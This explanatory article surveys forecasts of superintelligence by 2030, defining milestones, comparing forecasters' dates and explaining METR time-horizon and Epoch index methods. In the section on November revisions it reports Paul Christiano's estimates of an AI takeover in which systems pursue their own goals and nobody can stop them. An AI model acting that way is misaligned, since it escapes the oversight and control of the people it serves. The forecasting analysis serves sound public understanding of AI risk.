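# Superintelligence by 2030: the forecasts, and how to tell whether a lab is on track

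## What does "superintelligence" mean, and what does a date for it refer to?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to planning a business. Nobody had built it by late 2026. Several AI companies and independent forecasters think it could exist before 2030, and since November 2026 some have named 2027. Other researchers think even human-level AI is decades away. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will improve. But some of it arises because people use the word "superintelligence" for different systems, or because some dates refer to a system's first appearance inside a laboratory and others to its effects on the economy.

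The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Researchers now call this loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, recursive self-improvement. In the strict sense of the term, no humans take part. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That is too strong, because it would follow only if each generation of machines gained enough ability to make up for the growing difficulty of the next improvement, and forecasters still dispute whether it would.

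In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and most later definitions resemble his. His "virtually" allows a few exceptions that Good's wording rules out. Both definitions are weak targets for a forecast because an observer examining a real system could not easily tell whether it qualified.

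### How AI systems improve

Companies train AI models in two broad stages. In the first, the model predicts the next word across an enormous collection of text, and a training procedure adjusts it after each error. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program. A person or another program scores each attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies turn many of these models into AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

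Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and that of its successor, GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25, about 67 times as much.

Buying more chips is only one way to a better model. Researchers also find methods that reach the same performance with less computation, and forecasters call this algorithmic progress. To put both on one scale they multiply them:

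effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

If a company trains its next model with ten times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used this conversion in a 2020 report on AI timelines, and it is central to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. In most runs, more than half of the progress comes from software rather than added chips. This is one reason forecasters care so much about AI that can do AI research, which could improve the software without waiting for a new factory.

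The multiplication treats better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable, and it does not include training data as a separate factor. The group's simulation implicitly assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, suspects that modeling data properly would push the dates back a little, at least if AI-generated text turns out to be a poor substitute for human-written text.

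Effective compute describes what goes into a model. To assess the model's capabilities, forecasters mostly look at its time horizon and its score on the capabilities index. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The capabilities index is a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.

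### The rungs below superintelligence

Nobody can test directly for Bostrom's definition, so forecasters have chosen earlier milestones to track. The AI Futures Project has the most detailed set, and others now use its terms.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the group makes it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the programming at a leading AI company | Without its human programmers, the company would go as fast as it would with those programmers and no AI |
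| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All of AI research | It chooses and interprets experiments as well as a research staff in which everyone matched the best person |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
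| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than the best humans | It stands above the best human by twice the distance between the best human and the median professional |

Put more simply, a leading lab with an automated coder would sooner give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A lab with an SAR would, roughly, choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

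To pass these tests, a system must do the work within a compute limit. The limit is 5% of the company's compute for an automated coder and 1% for an SAR. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of those remote jobs at once, using half of the computing power available for AI in the US. Because the test covers only remote jobs, a TED-AI might be unable to do physical work such as fixing a tap.

If skill is measured in standard deviations, with *m* for the median professional, *t* for the best human and *s* for the AI, "twice the distance" means that superintelligence requires *s* − *t* = 2(*t* − *m*). If the best human at some task stands 5 standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 3.5 million, the AI must stand 15 above it, a level that no human population of realistic size would contain. Few tasks have a scale to which this formula can be applied. Nobody knows, for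 example, what 15 standard deviations of skill at running a ministry would look like. The AI Futures Project also calls its step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else "very rough", so its dates for the top two rungs deserve less trust than its dates for the automated coder.

A system can reach one milestone without reaching the next. Suppose a company has enough chips for twenty large experiments a month. Its AI writes and debugs the code for all twenty overnight and keeps the runs from crashing, so the company no longer needs programmers. But when the AI chooses the experiments, it proposes small variations on last month's, and a good researcher can see at a glance that fifteen of them would teach the company nothing. This AI is an automated coder but not an SAR, because it lacks research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.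 Writing code faster doesn't make up for this, because the company still has chips for only twenty runs.

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* required its first coding milestone, the "superhuman coder", to carry out experiments at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer, but not to think them up or rank them. Two of the forecasters expected the first such coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher, though this was not part of the definition. If they are right, the gap between the first milestone and the second may be short.

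The group has since changed its milestones, so comparing its forecasts over time can be misleading. The automated coder replaced the superhuman coder as its headline milestone and has a weaker efficiency requirement. The group kept the name "superhuman AI researcher" but made that milestone easier to meet. The 2025 version had to match the company's best researchers sped up 30 times and made 30 times more numerous, while the newer version only has to match the best researchers as they are.

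### Looser uses of the words

Outside this small circle, people use the terms much less consistently. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can. The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the term because people define it so differently, and uses it only to refer loosely to the whole set of milestones. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, found the same inconsistency in newer terms such as "frontier AI" and "foundation model", which writers often use interchangeably.

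The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event should come soon after the first, if not before it. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the phrasing, and it is a reason to distrust any survey result reported without the exact question.

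OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because "most" could mean little more than half and "humans" need not mean the best ones. A system could meet this definition and still perform worse than a leading surgeon or trial lawyer in their own field.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has used "superintelligence" in two different senses. In an open letter of July 2025, he promised everyone "personal superintelligence", which he described as an assistant that knows its owner deeply and helps with that person's goals. A reader could take this to mean a very good version of an existing product. That same week, he told investors that superintelligence meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, a definition as strict as Good's.

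The US government uses the term most broadly, for AI in general. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". A week earlier, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The order, published in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their official correspondence, websites and reports. Section 3 gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, including email spam filters. A US agency that writes about Super Intelligence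 is therefore not claiming that machines have overtaken people.

This may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress can put one into statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Even specialists blur the levels, sometimes on purpose. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, counted an SAR as a form of superintelligence, two levels below the one the AI Futures Project calls by that name. He reasons that a lab with an SAR would use it to build better AI and quickly reach the higher levels. If he is right, the choice of definition barely changes the date. But in the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from an SAR to superintelligence takes a matter of months in the fastest cases, while in others the acceleration fizzles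 out until more chips arrive. In the slow cases, the date of an SAR is a poor guide to the date of superintelligence.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast is a probability distribution: the forecaster spreads 100% over all the possible dates, including "never". The headline year is only a summary of it, and different summaries of the same distribution can sit years apart. Take a forecaster, invented for the purpose, who gives superintelligence these chances:

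| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 13% | 50% |
| 2030 | 8% | 58% |
| Later, or never | 42% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, provided that the last 42% is spread thinly over many years. Even so, the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without superintelligence. The median is the end of 2029, the date by which the forecaster thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived. AI forecasts tend to be lopsided like this, because an event predicted for the near future can come only a little earlier than predicted but can come decades later.

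The title *AI 2027* misled many readers in this way. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. A year ending without superintelligence would count only mildly against such a forecast.

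Good forecasters therefore publish more than one date, each with a probability. The AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. He has since moved his forecasts much earlier, so it also matters when a forecast was made. In 2026 the AI Futures Project began planning quarterly updates.

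Many forecasts also carry a condition that headlines tend to drop. When the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in November 2026, its forecast for the SAR assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" (quoted by Mowshowitz). To get an overall probability from such a forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how likely the SAR would be if one happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an SAR by some date is 60% if nobody slows down and 10% if governments or companies do, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A forecaster with these numbers could call an SAR likely by that date if nobody slows down, but would put the overall chance below half.

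A date for superintelligence can also refer to different events. Mowshowitz lists several that people call "timelines", including when a system with a given ability first exists, when it first affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A lab could build such a system in private, months before the public hears of it. Unless a forecaster says otherwise, the dates in the following sections refer to when the system first exists anywhere, including inside a lab.

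Finally, some people use "by 2030" to mean before 1 January 2030, and others use it to mean by the end of that year. For the invented forecaster above, the two meanings give probabilities 8 percentage points apart. From here on, "by 2030" means by 31 December 2030.

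## Who has given dates, and for which milestone?

At the end of 2026, the published dates ran from 2027 to 2050, but few of the forecasters were predicting the same milestone. The earliest dates came from people who revised their views in November 2026, after a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewing private data, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

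### The forecasters who moved in November

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that all six authors at the AI Futures Project now thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

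If "likely" means more than 50%, every author's median date for an SAR is 2027 or earlier. Eli Lifland's previous median was about 2030, according to a quote from him in thezvi. Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group, but in August he gave an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors calculated the date in several ways and got results from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

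The group's dates had moved before, in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the original scenario of April 2025 as reaching superintelligence by early 2028. By January 2026 the date was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, while Kokotajlo said his own prediction was "around 2030". Those two dates differ partly because the 2034 date came from the group's model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the output of the group's models from its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which they adjust that output using their own judgement.

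In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter, but a reader commenting on its blog noticed that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that his estimated chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. Less than three months later, the lowest figure in the group's range was 35%.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. In *AI #194*, he told readers to prepare both for a wild 2027 and for life still looking mostly normal in 2029. He also thinks many forecasters were catching up on evidence they should have accepted months earlier, because METR had largely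 confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. If he is right, some of the November jump reflects forecasters updating late rather than a sudden change in AI.

Paul Christiano's revision is harder to interpret because he gave numbers for several events. Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the first of three public lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He said no quantitative model of this risk exists and any number is a subjective opinion.

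Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence arrives within a year if development does not slow. His one-year figure for a loss of control is lower, nearer 10% than 1%. That makes sense, since a takeover requires a very capable system that also turns against people and wins. Infobae reports that in September he put a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three.

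These are large changes for Christiano. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 15% chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. That milestone differs from the one he used in 2026, but both describe AI far beyond human ability. He gave a longer horizon in the second lecture, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years, which would be November 2030, the world could have billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything.

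### What the companies have said

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given the most precise forecast of anyone at an AI company. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that he put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Clark wrote that month in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI able to do this could arrive within two years, "and possibly sooner". An attendee's account, softanimalsiyer's *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026), also gives 2028.

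Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the prediction would probably not come true. Amodei's own forecast in February 2026 was less specific. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), he gave his "country of geniuses in a data center" a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and thought it might come within a few years or even in 2026.

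In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI repeated its target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sensibly aim for a date it will probably miss, so this target is not a forecast of when OpenAI thinks such a system will exist.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave no date for superintelligence when he spoke at an Amazon Web Services conference in December 2026. Business Standard (2026) reports that he expected the acceleration to continue through 2027 and said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Taken literally, that would mean superintelligence within a product cycle, but nobody could check the claim because he did not say what the models would be smarter at.

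Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a more specific argument in November, also without a date. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his claim that models are now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field but still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". His evidence was a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. An Anthropic mathematician claimed to have found it with Claude two days before Raj's article, and mathematicians were still checking it. Even if the proof holds, "experimentation" is a large exception, because an SAR differs from an automated coder in its ability to choose and interpret experiments.

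### Independent researchers and surveys

Other researchers' estimates vary widely. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told an NDTV conference in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. In June, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that it could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed (2026). Both said "could", which someone who thinks the chance is only 10% can also say.

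In August 2026, Greenblatt told Patel that his median dates were around 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research and development, and around 2033 for AI that beats humans at any job. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put the chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI is probably about a decade away and argues for keeping a wide range of dates in mind, according to the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

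The surveys give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

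AI Impacts, a research group, has a longer series of surveys of people who publish at AI conferences. Respondents' median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey, and 2042 in the round that collected answers in December 2024.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To meet the first definition, a system must pass a short list of tests, including a college-entrance maths exam and a video game. The second definition is harder to meet and includes a physical task, assembling a model car from written instructions.

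### The dates side by side

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Date stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, six authors | SAR | Likely in 2027; Lifland's median is 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 Nov 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, six authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 Nov 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | – | Nov 2026 |
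| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development does not slow | Nov 2026 |
| Alex Turner | Superintelligence | "Could" be 12–18 months away | – | Oct 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | – | Sept 2026 |
| Jack Clark | AI that builds its successor without humans | 60% by end of 2028 | – | May 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Superintelligence | "Could" come in 2–3 years | – | June 2026 |
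| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | About 2030–31 | – | Aug 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI better than humans at any job | Median about 2033 | – | Aug 2026 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 | – | June 2026 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Probably about a decade away | – | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | – | July 2026 |
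| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | – | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better than humans at every task | Median 2042 | – | Dec 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

### How much of the gap is real disagreement?

The dates in the first and last rows are 23 years apart, partly because they are for different milestones. The two Metaculus questions differ by about four years, and Greenblatt's two milestones by two or three. The difference is much larger if the milestone is the use of AI rather than its existence. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that ten years or more would pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

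The gap between two median dates can also be a misleading estimate of the wait between milestones. Greenblatt told Patel that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the next milestone probably within a year, yet his median dates for the two are more than a year apart. These statements are consistent. For example, imagine five equally likely scenarios in which full automation arrives in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2035 and 2045, and the next milestone follows after 1, 1, 3, 1 and 10 years respectively. The median wait is one year, but the median dates are 2031 and 2034, three years apart, because both medians fall in the scenario with the three-year wait.

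Differences in definition do little to explain the Forecasting Research Institute's late dates. Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Covering every such occupation is a strict requirement, but the 90th percentile is a lower standard than that for a TED-AI, which has to match top experts. The AI Futures Project gives a TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the institute's experts expect something broadly similar more than two decades later.

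Removing the conditions doesn't close the gap either. The institute's median participant gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Half of that puts the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, so their unconditional median must fall after 2050. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers. The AI Futures Project's dates would also move later without their condition.

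The survey dates matter more, because every row from before November 2026 predates METR's report. Lifland moved his median about three years earlier after reading it. The same three-year shift would bring the median of the institute's experts only to 2047. But Lifland's expected wait fell from roughly four years to one, and cutting the experts' 24-year wait by the same proportion would put their median at about 2032. The panel might not react to the report as he did, so its figure is best read as an opinion from spring 2026.

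A fairer comparison uses forecasts made at about the same time for similar milestones. In mid-2026, Greenblatt said 2033, Alexander said 2034 and the institute's experts said 2050 for AI that could do most or all professional work. None of them had seen METR's report. Their forecasts still differ by about 16 years, roughly two-thirds of the original 23-year gap, and differences in wording and timing explain little of that.

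An older pair of surveys points the same way. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier forecasting survey whose median answer was 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. A third of the 413 participants answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and the rest afterwards, so the answers come from about the same time as AI Impacts' 2042 forecast. AI Impacts also asked about physical tasks, which accounts for some of the 12-year gap. If physical work adds as much as the whole difference between the two Metaculus questions, about eight years remain unexplained. Those probably reflect who answered, since people who volunteer to forecast AI progress are likely to take fast progress more seriously than the average AI researcher does.

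Forecasters often disagree about what the evidence means rather than what it will be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. They differ over how strongly a rising benchmark score indicates progress towards human-level AI, so they could see the same scores rise for years without coming closer to agreement.

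The forecasters who revised their dates in November are much closer together. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether an SAR in 2027 is more likely than not, but their estimates could be only 10 or 20 percentage points apart. Christiano's one-in-three estimate is for a higher milestone than TED-AI and a slightly shorter period, so it is consistent with the lower half of the AI Futures Project's range.

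### Who has a stake in the answer?

Clark and Amodei helped found Anthropic, which was selling shares to the public for the first time that month. Zvi's *AI #195* dates the offering to 19 November 2026, nine days after the AI Futures Project's update. Altman spoke at an event where OpenAI and Amazon announced an expanded partnership. Investors and customers will pay more for a technology they think is about to transform the economy, so executives have a reason to make it sound close. Wang has the same incentive at Meta, though he used his post to ask the industry to change course.

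Campaigners have a different reason to prefer early dates. The AI Futures Project's November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Mowshowitz also argues that the world needs more time. Christiano wants AI companies to slow down and runs the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI do what its makers intend. Infobae repeats the technology site Gizmodo's point that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Jonas Vollmer, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, also has a financial link to Anthropic, because he works at Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in the company.

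Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later at the end of 2025, even though early dates would have served its campaign better. Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, has called for a slowdown, which conflicts with the commercial interests of the company whose foundation he helps govern.

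## How do forecasters turn measured trends into a date?

Outsiders can't check a forecaster's motives, but they can check the arithmetic behind a published date. Most forecasters with a model start from a quantity that has risen steadily as AI improved, such as the length of task a model can complete. They estimate how fast it has grown, decide what level would mean that the milestone has arrived, and work out when the trend gets there. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the calculation fits on one line:

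date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ current level)

Forecasters estimate the time remaining by multiplying the number of doublings left by the time each one takes. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target level to the current level. A quantity that has to grow from 10 to 80 must double three times, which takes a year and a half if each doubling takes six months. Forecasters agree on this formula but disagree about the inputs, especially the target level.

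### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, most of them programming problems that a computer can mark. It times the people and uses the average of their successful attempts as the length of the task. Where nobody succeeded, it estimates a length. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, assuming that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

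P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its 80% horizon at only one hour. Philip Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that 80% horizons have also grown exponentially.

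A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a skilled person would need for the task, not how long a model can work unattended.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
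| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction that March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then. According to Todd, the longest of those tasks took about 30 hours. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate drops to half.

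METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports new results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

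The doubling time depends on which years go into the fit. In January METR calculated 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates cluster around four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

Two reanalyses suggest that the growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In one, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler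 could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily each time the human time needed for a task doubles. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but it doesn't account for the later progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch, and in the following year the horizon grew twelvefold, doubling about every three months.

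### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark is a poor long-term measure because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 37 by Todd's count. A statistical procedure estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model's estimated ability rises if it does well on benchmarks where other models did badly. Models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores connect their tests.

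Epoch set the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the same acceleration in other measures but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

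Nobody knows what score a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would get on the index, so forecasters mostly use it to link other quantities. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. This agrees with METR's series, which is mildly reassuring, though the index and the series both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

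Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, with internal benchmarks. Todd says Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on AECI, whereas outsiders who placed the model on Epoch's scale found it on trend. He suspects that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader objected that both charts use the same Anthropic scores, and that one converts them so that it can include models from OpenAI and Google. If the reader is right, Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry, because Anthropic had been behind. This matters for the November forecasts because most of them rest on Anthropic's data.

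### From twelve hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and asks when a model will reach a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow by a factor of 167, or 7.4 doublings. The table also shows a shorter and a longer target.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | 89 days each | Four months each | 196 days each |
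|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | September 2028 | August 2029 | November 2031 |

For the one-year target, the choice of doubling time moves the date by more than two years. Errors in the starting point matter less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, the dates in the four-month column would be only about five months later.

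The reliability standard matters more. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes nine doublings, which at 4.2 months each would take until mid-2029.

The pace could also change. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast doublings since 2024 came largely from companies expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base. Once that training uses a large share of a company's chips, it can't keep growing so quickly. The essay's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If horizons doubled every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that, the one-year horizon would arrive in early 2029.

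### Why should a one-year horizon mean anything in particular?

A time horizon of one working year is a round number, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to a milestone. The AI Futures Project once used time horizons to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, but has become dissatisfied with them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

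One difficulty is that the same model has very different horizons on different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. A model might therefore finish a year-long job that is easy to check while still failing at much of an ordinary engineer's weekly work.

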